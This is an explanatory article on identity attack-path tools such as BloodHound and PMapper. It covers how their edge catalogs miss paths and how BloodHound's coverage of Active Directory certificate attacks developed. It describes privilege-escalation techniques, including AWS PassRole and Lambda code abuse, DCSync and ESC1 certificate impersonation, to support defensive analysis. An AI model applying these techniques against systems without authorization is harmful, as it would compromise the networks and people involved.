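# Attack paths that identity graph tools miss because they do not model the edge type

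## What is an identity attack path, and how does a tool find one?

An identity attack path is a sequence of steps that leads from one account in a computer network to control of another, each allowed by the network's own access rules. An attacker who has stolen a help-desk worker's password may be able to reset an administrator's password, log in as the administrator and take over the company's servers. The attack needs no software bug. Someone gave the help desk the right to reset passwords, probably for a good reason, and nobody noticed that it could lead to control of the servers.

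A large organization has thousands of accounts and too many access rights to trace by hand. Several tools therefore turn the access rules into a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and search it for routes. BloodHound, developed by the security company SpecterOps, does this mainly for Microsoft's Active Directory and Azure. PMapper (Principal Mapper) does it for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, use these tools to find a way in, and defenders use them to find and close the same routes first.

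### Who holds permissions, and how

Active Directory is the service where organizations with Windows networks keep their accounts and access rules. It divides these into domains, each with its own servers, called domain controllers. A principal is an identity that can hold permissions. Microsoft's *Security principals* lists users, computers, groups, and any process that runs under a user's or computer's account as principals. Members of a group get the group's permissions. When a user signs in, Windows issues a token that lists the user's groups, and it checks that token whenever the user tries to open or change something. Adding a new employee to a "Service Desk" group therefore gives the employee all of that group's permissions.

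Active Directory stores each permission on the object it protects. An access control entry sets out one user's or group's access to one object, according to Microsoft's *How Access Control Works in Active Directory Domain Services*. For example, an entry on Bob's account might let Service Desk reset his password. An organizational unit is a container inside a domain that holds accounts and other containers. Administrators use it to give others limited control over its contents. In an example from Microsoft's *Creating an Organizational Unit Plan*, a group of help-desk technicians can reset passwords for a particular set of users but cannot create users.

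In AWS, a user is an identity for a person or a program. A role is an identity with its own permissions that, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, supplies temporary credentials to whoever assumes it. For example, a night-shift engineer might assume a "database-repair" role for an hour. Policies are documents that define what a user or role may do, to which resources and under what conditions. One policy might allow a user only to read the files in a single storage folder.

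PassRole is the most important AWS permission for this subject. It lets a principal hand an existing role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* uses the example of Lambda, a service that runs small programs for customers. A developer creates a Lambda function and names a role for it, and Lambda assumes that role every time the function runs. The developer needs permission to create functions and PassRole permission for that role. The role must trust Lambda and belong to the same AWS account as the developer.

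None of these conditions requires the role to have fewer permissions than the developer. A developer who isn't allowed to read the payroll database can write a function that reads it, if they have permission to pass the function a role with access to payroll. This is an escalation technique, which uses the permissions someone has to gain others they were not given. For this reason, AWS in most cases advises against granting PassRole over all roles at once.

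### From a snapshot to a graph

First, a program called a collector reads the configuration and writes it to files. BloodHound's collector for Active Directory is SharpHound. According to SpecterOps' *SharpHound Community Edition*, by default it queries a domain controller for group memberships, trust links between domains, the tree of organizational units and "abusable rights" on objects. It then tries to contact every Windows computer in the domain to determine who belongs to its local administrators group and who is logged on. The analyst loads the resulting files, a snapshot of the configuration at one moment, into BloodHound.

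A snapshot can be incomplete in ordinary ways. SharpHound has a mode that contacts only domain controllers, and SpecterOps does not list login sessions among the data that mode collects. Even a full scan catches few sessions, because people log on and off all day. According to older BloodHound documentation, a single scan finds between 5 and 15% of the sessions on the network. Group memberships and directory permissions change much more slowly, so one scan is usually enough for those.

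Next, rules turn the facts into nodes and edges. A node represents a principal or another object, such as a domain. An edge is a directed link between two nodes, meaning that whoever controls the first can use or take control of the second. Robbins (2025) explains in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* that a group membership edge runs from the user to the group, because the member gains the group's privileges but the group gains no control over the member. Robbins, who co-created BloodHound, compares the resulting graph to a map of one-way streets, which is useful only if the streets connect.

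Some of these rules depend on Windows mechanisms that the graph does not show. If an administrator has logged on to a computer, BloodHound draws an edge from the computer to the administrator, because anyone with full control of the computer can steal the token that Windows keeps there for the administrator and use it to act as the administrator elsewhere. The graph has no node for the token. It has no node for an access control entry either, and instead draws an edge from the group that holds the right to the object the right covers. Robbins explains that the graph models the outcomes of the system's access decisions and leaves out how the system makes them.

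An edge type is a rule that defines which configuration facts produce a given kind of edge. The full set of edge types in one version of a tool is its edge catalog. BloodHound's first model, from 2016, had three kinds of node and three kinds of edge, and SpecterOps has added many more since.

PMapper follows the same steps for AWS. It gathers an account's users, roles and policies, makes each user and role a node, and draws an edge wherever one of them can gain access to another. To find these edges, it has to work out what each user or role may do when all the relevant policies are combined. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) describes how PMapper simulates AWS's authorization rules on the analyst's own machine, including the limits that an organization can impose on all its accounts.

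*IAM-Deescalate*, an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a five-node example of a tool's output. User A can assume role B. Role B can create a new access key for user C or change C's password. It can also pass role D to a virtual machine that B controls. User E has no links to the other nodes. Only C and D are administrators.

The last step is a search that starts from a chosen principal and follows arrows until it reaches the target or runs out of arrows. In Unit 42's example, A has no permission over C but can reach it through B. Removing B's arrows to C and D would protect the administrators from both A and B. PMapper runs this search for the whole account. According to Steringer's summary in DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, the tool marks as an administrator any principal that can effectively perform every operation on every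 resource, then looks for non-administrators who can pivot to one. It can answer narrower questions the same way, such as whether a user who isn't allowed to read a stored file could launch a virtual machine that is allowed to read it.

### Edges that the search may follow

A search that followed every edge would report many routes that do not work, because some rights are useful to an attacker only in combination. BloodHound therefore classifies edge types as traversable or non-traversable. SpecterOps defines an edge as traversable if the principal at its start can take enough control of the node at its end to exploit that node's own outgoing edges. For example, the right to reset Bob's password is traversable because an attacker can set a new password, log in as Bob and use his privileges. An edge is non-traversable if the relationship alone does not give that control. BloodHound keeps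 non-traversable edges in the graph for analysts to inspect, but its path search ignores them.

The standard example is an attack called DCSync. A domain usually has several domain controllers, which synchronize their copies of the directory by requesting changes from one another. Other programs, such as Microsoft's tool for synchronizing a local directory with its cloud counterpart, sometimes need to make similar requests (Secure Ideas, 2022). Active Directory therefore has replication permissions that an administrator can grant to an ordinary account, and two of them matter here.

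BloodHound names the first GetChanges. Secure Ideas describes it as the base right, without which the other replication rights do not work. The second is GetChangesAll, and it covers the sensitive part: Microsoft's *DS-Replication-Get-Changes-All* defines it as the right that allows replication of secret domain data. An account with only the first can request changes but gets no secrets. An account with only the second lacks the base right it needs to make the request. With both, as SpecterOps' *DCSync* explains, the account can pose as a replication partner and obtain the password hash of any principal it likes, the domain's Administrator included. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and in Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash itself.)

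BloodHound records the rights GetChanges and GetChangesAll as separate non-traversable edges from the principal to the domain. After loading the snapshot, it runs a post-processing stage that looks for set patterns in the graph and adds new edges where it finds them. Wherever one principal has both rights over a domain, it adds a traversable edge named DCSync. SpecterOps calls this a composite edge, meaning a single link that the tool derives from several facts, none of which gives control alone. A search from that principal then finds a one-step path to the domain, whereas before post-processing it found no path through these rights.

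The same right can be part of more than one rule. SpecterOps notes that GetChanges together with a third replication right produces a different composite edge, for reading the local administrator passwords that some organizations store in the directory.

Robbins uses an example from Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory, to show how such a rule is written. Bob has the role of Application Administrator for the whole directory. Someone who knows Entra well can tell that Bob can therefore add a new password-like secret to any application's account in that directory and log in as the application. The rule writer then matches each part of that statement to a part of the graph (the user, the role, the scope of the assignment, and the application accounts inside that scope) and has post-processing draw an edge from Bob to each of those accounts. Most of the effort goes into working out what the role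 allows. The snapshot already contained every fact about Bob's role, but the search has no edge to follow until a person works out what those facts make possible and writes the rule.

### Graph tools and pattern scanners

Other tools check permissions without building a graph. Pacu, an AWS attack toolkit from Rhino Security Labs, includes a scan that compares each principal's permissions with a list of dangerous combinations. Cloudsplaining, a reporting tool that began at Salesforce, does much the same for each policy. A typical entry in its *Privilege Escalation Findings* pairs PassRole with the permission to start a virtual machine. Someone with both can start a machine with a powerful role and use that role's permissions from inside it.

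Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, a comparison from September 2021, showed what this approach misses. If a principal got PassRole from one policy and the right to start virtual machines from another, Cloudsplaining missed the combination because it judged each policy separately, while Pacu and PMapper considered the policies together. If Alice could assume a role that could make itself an administrator, Pacu and Cloudsplaining could flag the role but not Alice because, unlike PMapper, they did not follow chains. These results apply to the 2021 versions, though Rhino Security Labs' *IAMActionHunter* also acknowledges that Pacu's scan can miss routes whose permissions are spread across several roles.

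PMapper draws a PassRole edge only if the account contains a role that the service can assume. The pattern scanners Pacu and Cloudsplaining report the dangerous combination of permissions either way. Bishop Fox valued this because the combination becomes an attack path if someone later creates such a role.

Both kinds of tool work from a list that people wrote. Cloudsplaining's documentation credits its entries to Rhino Security Labs, whose *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* set out 21 methods. The creator of Bishop Fox's test suite later extended that list to 31. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud*, most of the additions came from reading PMapper's source code. Because the lists have partly grown out of one another, a technique missing from one has a fair chance of being missing from the next. Graph search can join known steps into routes that no author imagined,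 but each step must still match a rule that somebody wrote.

### Permission and reachable authority

The gap between what an account may do and what it can bring about is older than these tools. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, calls the first permission and the second authority. Permission covers the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a system's password file and Bob may not, but Alice is free to talk to Bob and sends him copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. Karp gives a shorter example in a mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). If you may call a service that updates a database when you call it, you have authority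 to make that update.

The developer with PassRole is in Bob's position. The access rules give the developer no permission to read payroll, but the developer can still read it through a function. A list of the developer's permissions would not show this access. An account's reachable authority is everything it could come to control through any chain of permitted actions, and defenders would like an attack-path tool to measure it.

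Bob's case differs from an attack path because Bob gets the file only if Alice chooses to send it. His actual authority therefore depends on her behavior as well as on the arrangement of permissions. Miller and Shapiro point out that one can ignore behavior and reason from the arrangement alone, which amounts to assuming that every party is hostile. This gives an upper limit on what Bob could ever obtain, so it can reliably rule access out, but can only show that access is possible. Attack-path analysis makes nearly the same assumption, with better reason, since an attacker who has taken over Alice's account decides what Alice sends. However, it can reliably rule access out only if the graph includes every way access can spread, and a hand-written edge catalog does not guarantee that.

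A false negative is a path that exists in the real system but is missing from the tool's report. The opposite error, a false positive, is a reported path that would fail in practice. Robbins gives the example of a firewall that blocks the remote login an edge relies on. A false negative can come from the snapshot, as when an administrator logged on an hour after the scan, and collecting the data again may fix it. It can also come from the catalog, in which case fresh data will not help. Unit 42 found a case of this second kind while testing a program that repairs risky AWS accounts. One test role could escalate by passing a more powerful role to a notebook in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. Cloudsplaining reported no escalation risk for that role before or after the repair.

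## Why can a tool not report a path whose edge type it lacks?

If nobody has written an edge type for a technique, the graph has no edge for it, and an attack-path search stops there even if a real attacker could continue. A standard graph search visits every node it can reach through the graph's edges, so the missing edge, rather than the search algorithm, causes the gap.

### What the search computes

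Let C be the tool's edge catalog and s the principal where the search starts. Reach_C(s) is the set of nodes the search can reach from s along traversable edges produced by the rules in C. T(s), the reachable authority of s, is the set of everything s could actually come to control. A defender wants to know T(s), but the tool computes Reach_C(s).

Suppose first that every modelled edge is real, meaning that whoever controls its start node can take control of its end node. Every path the tool reports then works in practice, because an attacker who starts with control of s can take each node on the path in turn. So Reach_C(s) ⊆ T(s).

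If a larger catalog D contains every edge type in C plus some others, its graph contains all the edges in C's graph, and therefore all the paths, so Reach_C(s) ⊆ Reach_D(s). The two sets may be equal, for instance if the new edges all start at nodes that are unreachable from s.

The tool therefore gives a lower bound on authority. If it reports that an account can reach 30 nodes, the true number is 30 or more. If it reports none, the true number is zero or more, which is true of any account. An empty report does show that, based on the snapshot, no chain made up entirely of techniques in C leads out of the account. But a chain with even one step outside C could still exist, so an upper bound on authority requires a different kind of argument.

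### How one missing edge type can hide 520 pairs

Suppose 40 developers can change the code of a Lambda function. The function runs as role R, and R can assume 12 other roles. The developers can then use a technique listed in Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation*, which is to update the code of an existing function that has a privileged role.

The developers do not need PassRole for this. AWS checks PassRole when someone assigns a role to a resource, and the security company Plerion (2026) points out that whoever deployed the function already did that, perhaps months ago. Any new code in the function runs with R's permissions.

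A tool whose catalog contains only role assumption draws 12 edges, one from R to each of the other roles. No edge starts at any of the 40 developers, so a search from a developer finds no path.

Someone then adds one edge type, which links any principal who is allowed to change a function's code to the role the function runs as. If the snapshot already includes the developers' permissions, the tool can now draw 40 more edges, one from each developer to R. Each developer can then reach 13 roles, R itself and the 12 others through R, which gives 40 × 13 = 520 new pairs of a developer and a reachable role. Of these pairs, 40 are the new edges themselves, and the other 480 come from combining the new edges with role-assumption edges that were already in the graph.

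The number of hidden pairs depends on who can reach the start of the missing edge and what can be reached from its end. If R could assume no other roles, the same gap would hide only 40 pairs. If five help-desk workers could reset the developers' passwords, and the catalog already covered password resets, those five could also reach the same 13 targets, raising the total to 585. So the number of techniques missing from a catalog is a poor measure of how much authority the tool overlooks in a particular account.

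Bishop Fox's 2021 comparison shows this gap in real tools. The graph tool AWSPX covered role assumption but not changes to an existing function's code. Going by those results, AWSPX would have found no path from any of the 40 developers, while PMapper, which covered both techniques, would have found all 520 pairs. Pacu and Cloudsplaining covered changes to the code but not role assumption.

tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* (2021) describes a similar case from a customer's security review. The customer's developers could attach existing roles to Lambda functions and update the code. One of those roles could create new access policies, so any developer could have used a function to create an administrator policy. The reviewer found this while reading policy files and suspected that nobody at the customer knew.

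### When some modelled edges are false

The lower bound holds only if every modelled edge is real, and some are not. For example, BloodHound's Contains edge runs from a container, such as an organizational unit, to each object inside it, and represents two different ways of attacking those objects.

One way uses a Group Policy Object, a bundle of settings that Windows applies to the users and computers in a container. An attacker who can edit the bundle can use it to attack those users and computers. The other way uses inheritance. Objects normally inherit the permissions set on their container, so an attacker who controls the container can add a permission there for the objects to inherit. But administrators can block inheritance on a particular object, and then only the permissions set on the object itself take effect, as Microsoft's *View/Configure Protected ACL and Fixing Broken Inheritance*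 (2009) explains.

Active Directory blocks inheritance by default for its most powerful groups, including Domain Admins. Every 60 minutes, it overwrites these groups' permissions from a template that turns inheritance off, according to simondotsh, a blogger who assesses Active Directory networks. Full control of the container that holds Domain Admins therefore does not give control of the group through inheritance, but BloodHound still showed a path there. If simondotsh had not checked the data more closely, he or she would have reported about twice as many users with a path to domain administration as had one.

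Deleting the Contains edge removes the false path, but it also removes the real path through Group Policy, which uses the same edge. To avoid this, simondotsh added edges from each Group Policy Object directly to the protected objects it could affect, then deleted the Contains edges leading to those objects.

Once false edges are possible, Reach_C(s) is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. Suppose a tool reports that an account can reach A, B and C, when the account can actually reach B, C and D. The tool includes A because of a false edge and omits D because it lacks an edge type, yet the total is still correct. An analyst can discover that a false edge has made a reported path wrong by trying the path, but a missing edge type can make a report of "no path" wrong without giving the analyst anything to try.

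Some false edges come from deliberate simplification. Active Directory entries can deny access as well as grant it, but Robbins says that BloodHound's designers left denials out of the model because they had found them extremely rare across hundreds of networks. Other false edges come from rules that were too loose, several of which SpecterOps has tightened. According to its notes, version 7.3.0 applies stricter checks before drawing three common kinds of permission edge. An older edge, TrustedBy, recorded that one domain trusted another, and simondotsh had found that it led to paths between domains that an attacker could not use. SpecterOps replaced it with four more precise edges in version 7.4.0.

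An upgrade to BloodHound can therefore remove paths as well as add them. According to SpecterOps, version 7.6.0 stopped the path search from following Contains and added four more precise edges to use instead. Version 8.0.0 reversed the change because it slowed the product down (SpecterOps, 2025). SpecterOps' *Contains* now marks the edge as traversable again and warns only that permissions on a parent "may" pass down. If a path disappears between two versions, the network may be no safer than before.

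### Four other reasons for a missed path

A tool can also miss a path whose edge types are all in its catalog, for example because the collector never obtained the data. By default, current versions of Windows let only administrators remotely list the members of a computer's local groups, according to SpecterOps' *SharpHound Data Collection and Permissions*. An analyst who runs SharpHound from an ordinary account can therefore read most of the directory but not these lists.

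The missing lists can hide the most serious problem on a network. SpecterOps' *Privileged Collection in SharpHound* gives an example with two groups of attack paths. One group looks clearly worse on directory data alone. But local group data shows that every user in the domain is an administrator of a computer where one of the other group's paths begins, which makes that other group the greater risk.

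How a tool handles missing data determines whether it misses real paths or reports false ones. Active Directory's certificate service issues certificates that accounts can use to log in, and researchers number the attacks on it ESC1, ESC2 and so on. To draw edges for ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10, BloodHound needs settings from the domain controllers, which only their administrators can read by default. Without these settings, it cannot draw the edges and may miss real paths. For ESC3, it needs data on restrictions placed on accounts that request certificates for other people. If it cannot collect that data, it assumes there are no restrictions, because Windows sets none by default. If that assumption is wrong, it reports a false path.

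Data can also go missing after collection. SpecterOps' *Do You Own Your Permissions, or Do Your Permissions Own You?* (2025) notes that BloodHound's developers cannot assume an upload is complete, because an analyst might load only the computer file or only the domain file.

A second reason is that the tool has both the edge type and the data but evaluates the permission rules wrongly. For example, Cloudsplaining scanned each policy separately, so it missed PassRole in one policy combined with a launch permission in another. This design is still in use. Prowler's *Ensure no Customer Managed IAM policies allow actions that may lead into Privilege Escalation* describes a cloud security scanner's current check, which passes or fails a policy rather than a user or role.

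Tools can also make mistakes when they evaluate AWS policies. A policy can allow every action except those on a list, and Bishop Fox found that Pacu did not handle such policies correctly. None of the four tools in the comparison fully evaluated the conditions that policies can attach to a permission, although PMapper could do so in some manual queries. Some conditions depend on facts that a tool may be unable to collect, such as the network address a request will come from.

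BloodHound has also had faults of this kind. Active Directory can allow an account to log on to certain services on behalf of other users, and it lists those services in an attribute of the account. BloodHound represents this with the AllowedToDelegate edge type. According to SpecterOps (2026), until a fix in May 2026 the edge did not appear if the list had entries but the account lacked certain flags. SpecterOps' *Release Notes* (2026) also list a January fix for local-group relationships that BloodHound could calculate incorrectly.

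In other cases the tool has the relevant edges, but its designers have excluded them from path searches. BloodHound does this with the replication rights GetChanges and GetChangesAll. Suppose an account has GetChanges and can edit the membership of a group that has GetChangesAll. The account can add itself to the group and then use both rights to carry out DCSync. But in the snapshot neither the account nor the group has both rights, so BloodHound creates no DCSync edge. Its search also ignores the two separate rights, so it misses this path. In an older version, searches still followed the separate edges and returned false paths. simondotsh recommended that analysts delete those edges, but pointed out that this would hide paths like the one above. Designers exclude edges for various reasons, and not always because an attack is impossible.

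Finally, the network may have changed since the snapshot. If an administrator adds a contractor to a powerful group on Tuesday, Monday's snapshot does not include the membership. The graph can also include connections that no longer exist. SpecterOps' *Data Reconciliation and Retention* says that BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version, keeps a login session in the graph for three days by default, even if later scans no longer find it. It does this because it treats sessions as evidence of where people usually log on.

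### Finding the cause of a particular miss

If a penetration tester has shown that a path works but the tool did not report it, the analyst can start by searching for each step separately. In the example of the 40 developers, a search from R to the 12 roles succeeds but a search from a developer to R fails, so the problem is in that step. The analyst can then ask three questions about the failed step to distinguish the possible causes.

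| Cause | Is the edge type in the catalog? | Are the facts in the snapshot? | Is the edge in the graph? | What makes the path appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing edge type | No | Sometimes | No | A new rule, sometimes with new data |
| Data never collected | Yes | No | No | Wider collection |
| Change after the snapshot | Yes | No, or out of date | No | A fresh scan |
| Rules evaluated wrongly | Yes | Yes | No | A corrected rule |
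| Suppressed by design | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the search skips it | A query written by hand |

The analyst can look up BloodHound's edge types in its documentation. According to SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges*, each edge type has its own page, which shows the kinds of node it can connect and whether it is traversable. An older installation may lack some of the documented edge types, so the analyst has to account for the version in use.

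The collector's logs can show whether the facts reached the snapshot. SharpHound can write a file with each computer's result, and SpecterOps' *Troubleshoot Local Collection Coverage* explains the entries. They show, for example, whether a network port was closed, Windows refused access, or SharpHound skipped the machine because it does not run Windows. If the log shows that collection succeeded but the fact is absent, the network may have changed afterwards. A second scan with the same settings should show whether it did, as long as the configuration the tester used is still in place. BloodHound also stores a "last seen" date on every edge, which helps to identify old data.

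The analyst can look for the edge with a query in Cypher, the language for searching BloodHound's graph directly. SpecterOps notes that such a query can show the GetChanges and GetChangesAll edges, which the ordinary path search leaves out. If the query finds the edge, the path is missing because the path search excludes that edge by design. If the edge type exists and the facts are in the snapshot but there is still no edge, the likely cause is the rule that creates it.

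A test account can help show whether a tool misses a path because it lacks the technique or because it evaluates policies badly. Bishop Fox tested each technique in its simplest form, with all the necessary permissions in one policy and every other requirement in place. It tested complications separately, such as permissions split across two policies. A tool that misses the simple case probably lacks the technique, while one that reports the simple case but misses the split one has the technique in its catalog but evaluates policies badly. In 2021, none of the four tools reported even the simplest case of a principal that could send its own login key to a running virtual machine.

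A tool can miss the same path because it lacks the rule for an edge or because it lacks the data that the rule needs. In July 2026, SpecterOps (2026) added edges to BloodHound for a form of the certificate attack ESC14. In this form, an attacker who can edit a particular attribute of an account links the account to their own certificate and logs in as that account. The new edges require a newer version of SharpHound, BloodHound's data collector. An organization that upgraded BloodHound but kept its old collector would have the rule but not the data, so BloodHound would still miss the path.

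BloodHound's routine checks cannot reveal a missing edge type. SpecterOps' *Review Data Quality* describes charts that show how much of the local group and session data the collector obtained. Even if that data were complete and every edge had been seen that morning, the graph would still contain no edges for a technique outside the catalog. The tests above work because the penetration tester supplied the path. Without a supplied path, an analyst would notice the missing edge type only if they already knew of the technique.

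## What did the certificate-service attacks reveal about earlier clean results?

Between June 2021 and January 2024, BloodHound could report no path to domain control on a network where any employee could log in as a domain administrator. It missed routes through Active Directory Certificate Services, Microsoft's software for issuing digital certificates. BloodHound's developers knew about the gap because researchers at their own company, SpecterOps, had published the attacks.

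### How one user gets a certificate in another's name

A certificate is a signed electronic document that ties an identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. Whoever holds the private key can use the certificate to prove that identity, and Active Directory accepts some certificates in place of a password. Windows does not install the certificate service by default, but *Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) reports that large organizations use it widely.

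A server called a certificate authority (CA) issues the certificates. Administrators give it templates, which set out what a certificate is for, how long it lasts and who may request one. A user's computer generates the keys and sends the CA the public key and the name of a template. The CA checks that the user may request certificates from it, and then that the template's permissions allow the request. If both checks pass, it fills in the certificate according to the template, signs it and sends it back.

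The CA can take the name on the certificate from the user's directory entry, but a template can also let the requester supply a name in a field called the subject alternative name. The field has harmless uses, such as listing several web addresses on one website's certificate, but by default domain controllers also use it to decide which account a certificate belongs to.

Knudsen and Robbins give an example in *Analyzing and Executing ADCS Attack Paths with BloodHound*. Alice requests a certificate from such a template and enters Bob's name. The CA gives her a signed certificate for Bob. She presents it to a domain controller, which logs her in as Bob. If Bob is a domain administrator, Alice now controls the domain, although she never had any permission over Bob's account. Resetting Bob's password does not lock her out, because the certificate works without it.

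Schroeder and Christensen named this attack ESC1. Their paper numbered seven more, ESC2 to ESC8, and later researchers have continued the series.

### The delay between publication and the first edges

In their paper of 17 June 2021, Schroeder and Christensen wrote that nearly every network with the certificate service that they had examined for these weaknesses was vulnerable. They gave no count and drew only on networks they had assessed in their own work, so the finding does not give a rate for organizations in general. But it suggests that many earlier BloodHound searches had missed a working route to the whole domain.

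Some of this was already known. The security company Keyfactor had described the setting behind ESC6 in 2016, the year of BloodHound's first model. With that setting on, a CA accepts a name the requester chooses, even if the template does not allow requesters to choose one. BloodHound's first edge for ESC6 arrived in February 2024, more than seven years after Keyfactor described the setting. Schroeder and Christensen credit several other earlier writers and say that another researcher, Mark Gamache, had independently discovered many of the attacks.

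Microsoft did not close the routes in the meantime. It told Schroeder and Christensen that their finding was valid but did not meet its bar for a security update, so administrators had to find and correct their own settings. Schroeder and Christensen published an auditing tool for this with the paper and planned to hold back their attack tools for about 45 days.

They also promised BloodHound support, but warned that the subject was complicated and that they wanted to get it right. SpecterOps released the first support on 4 January 2024, 931 days after the paper, as an early-access option that covered ESC1 and an attack called GoldenCert. On 14 February, it made the feature generally available and added ESC3 and the first forms of ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10. SpecterOps already knew about the attacks before the delay. Its *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 1* (2024) attributes the delay to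 the difficulty of turning such a complex service into edges that are simple to use.

Other tools filled part of the gap. Oliver Lyak, a security researcher, wrote Certipy, a program for finding and exploiting certificate weaknesses, and published a modified copy of BloodHound with certificate support. An analyst who used Certipy alongside the official BloodHound still had to combine the results by hand. Suppose Certipy showed that the web team could use an unsafe template, and BloodHound showed that the help desk could reset a web team member's password. The help desk could then take over the domain, but neither program would have reported the whole route.

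### Nine conditions and one edge

ESC1 works only if nine conditions all hold. Several concern the forest, a group of one or more domains that share a configuration. SpecterOps explains how BloodHound records each condition, which required new node types for templates, CAs and the list of CAs whose certificates the forest accepts for logins.

| Condition for Alice's attack | How BloodHound records it |
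|---|---|
| 1. Alice may request certificates from the template | Enroll edge, or an edge for a broader right, from Alice to the template |
| 2. The template lets her choose the name | Property of the template |
| 3. The certificate works for logging in | Property of the template |
| 4. The request needs no manager's approval | Property of the template |
| 5. The request needs no additional signature | Property of the template |
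| 6. Alice may request certificates from the CA | Enroll edge from Alice to the CA |
| 7. Domain controllers accept the CA's certificates for logins | TrustedForNTAuth edge from the CA to the forest's list, and NTAuthStoreFor edge from the list to the forest root |
| 8. The CA's own certificate traces back to a trusted root CA | IssuedSignedBy edges from the CA up to the root CA, and RootCAFor edge from there to the forest root |
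| 9. The CA offers the template | PublishedTo edge from the template to the CA |

Only conditions 1 and 6 concern Alice's permissions. The other seven are settings that apply no matter who makes the request, so a list of Alice's permissions would show nothing alarming. Many employees need to request certificates in their own names, so the new edges in the table are non-traversable.

Post-processing looks for a template and a CA that together satisfy all nine conditions. If it finds a pair, it draws a composite edge named ADCSESC1 from Alice to the forest root domain. The edge ends there because Alice can log in as any user or computer in the forest.

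Because the ADCSESC1 edge hides so much detail, SpecterOps added a "Composition" view showing the nodes and edges behind it. In one of its examples, Alice can choose from four templates and two CAs. Correcting one template would leave three others, so the edge would remain.

Writing the rule also meant settling details that an attacker could ignore. The paper's list of requirements left out condition 9 because, when it isn't met, an attacker would not find the template on offer. For condition 3, a template can store its permitted uses in two attributes, so SpecterOps tested which one takes precedence. The two normally match, but when they differ, a program that reads only one could report a false path or miss a real one.

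Condition 6 has a similar complication. A CA keeps its permissions in its own Windows registry, and the directory holds a copy. Editing the copy does not change the CA's permissions. SharpHound tries to collect both and uses the registry version if it can get it.

GoldenCert needs fewer conditions. The computer that runs a CA normally holds the CA's private signing key, so an attacker who controls that computer can copy the key and forge certificates for anyone in the forest. According to SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 2* (2024), many organizations protect these computers too weakly because they mistakenly believe that only root CAs are critical. BloodHound now draws a GoldenCert edge from the computer to the domain if conditions 7 and 8 hold.

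Earlier versions treated a CA's computer much like any other server. If a junior administrator managed it, the graph had an edge from that person to the server but no certificate edge from the server to the domain. An analyst who knew which server ran the CA could have searched for paths to it by name, but nothing in the graph marked the server as a way into the domain.

### Why old snapshots could not be searched again

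Active Directory stores a domain's accounts, groups and computers in the domain partition. It stores certificate templates and certificate authorities in the Configuration partition, which all domains in the forest share. SpecterOps says that SharpHound traditionally read only the domain partition. SharpHound began collecting the certificate objects in version 2.3.0.

A snapshot from 2022 would therefore include Alice and her groups but not the template she could abuse. Loading it into a 2024 version of BloodHound would produce no ADCSESC1 edge, because the graph would have no template or CA to test against the nine conditions. In the earlier Entra example, by contrast, the snapshot contained every fact about Bob's role, and only the rule was missing.

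The missing data was easy to collect because SharpHound can read it from a single domain controller in the forest, using the same kind of directory query as before. But users had to run the new collector and, in January 2024, also turn on the early-access option.

A new scan could not settle whether a 2022 result had been wrong, because an administrator might have changed the templates since then. The CA's records can sometimes show whether anyone used the route. SpecterOps' *ADCSESC1* points out that the CA keeps a copy of each certificate it issues, which defenders can use to identify the requester and the account the requester meant to impersonate. Finding no suspicious certificates would not prove that the route was closed, since perhaps nobody had tried it. The records also omit certificates forged with a stolen CA key, because the CA never issued them.

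### Which attacks BloodHound covers now

The series has reached ESC16. BloodHound's coverage has grown release by release, and not in numerical order.

| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Coverage in BloodHound |
|---|---|---|
| ESC1 | A template that lets the requester choose the name | 4 January 2024 |
| ESC2 | A template for certificates with unrestricted uses | No edge |
| ESC3 | A template that lets its holder request certificates for other people | 14 February 2024 |
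| ESC4 | Permission to edit a template | 27 March 2024 |
| ESC5 | Permissions over other parts of the certificate system | Partial: GoldenCert and saved searches |
| ESC6 | A CA that accepts a chosen name with any template | 14 February and 4 March 2024 |
| ESC7 | Permission to manage the CA | 23 September 2025 |
| ESC8 | A login relayed to the CA's web pages | 22 April 2025 |
| ESC9, ESC10 | Weak matching of certificates to accounts | 14 February and 4 March 2024 |
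| ESC11, ESC16 | Unsafe settings on the CA | 16 November 2026 |
| ESC13 | A template that brings membership of a group | 9 May 2024 |
| ESC14 | Permission to link one's own certificate to another account | 29 July 2026, one form |

A search that covered ESC1 could still miss ESC4, a closely related attack. In ESC4, the template does not meet the nine conditions when SharpHound reads it, but an attacker can edit it so that it does. Schroeder and Christensen had seen several networks where the group containing all of a domain's computers could edit a template this way, so anyone who took over one computer could take over the domain. SpecterOps (2024) added a separate edge for ESC4 in version 5.8.0, twelve weeks after the edge for ESC1.

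ESC3 shows how a rule can lose detail when it becomes an edge. Some organizations appoint enrollment agents, who request certificates for others, for example to issue smart cards to staff. A CA can restrict which agent may use which template on behalf of which people. This restriction has three parties but an edge joins only two, so BloodHound records just the agent and the template. A reported ESC3 path may therefore be false, and SpecterOps advises analysts to check by hand which people the restriction covers and whether another rule denies the request.

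#### Attacks that depend on how domain controllers match certificates

ESC9 and ESC10 grew out of a flaw that Microsoft had tried to fix. Lyak had found that an attacker who controlled one account could change its name attributes, request a certificate for it, and use the certificate to log in as a different account. Microsoft's patch made certificate authorities add the requester's security identifier, a unique number for the account, to new certificates. A domain controller can compare that number with the account's own identifier and refuse the login if they differ.

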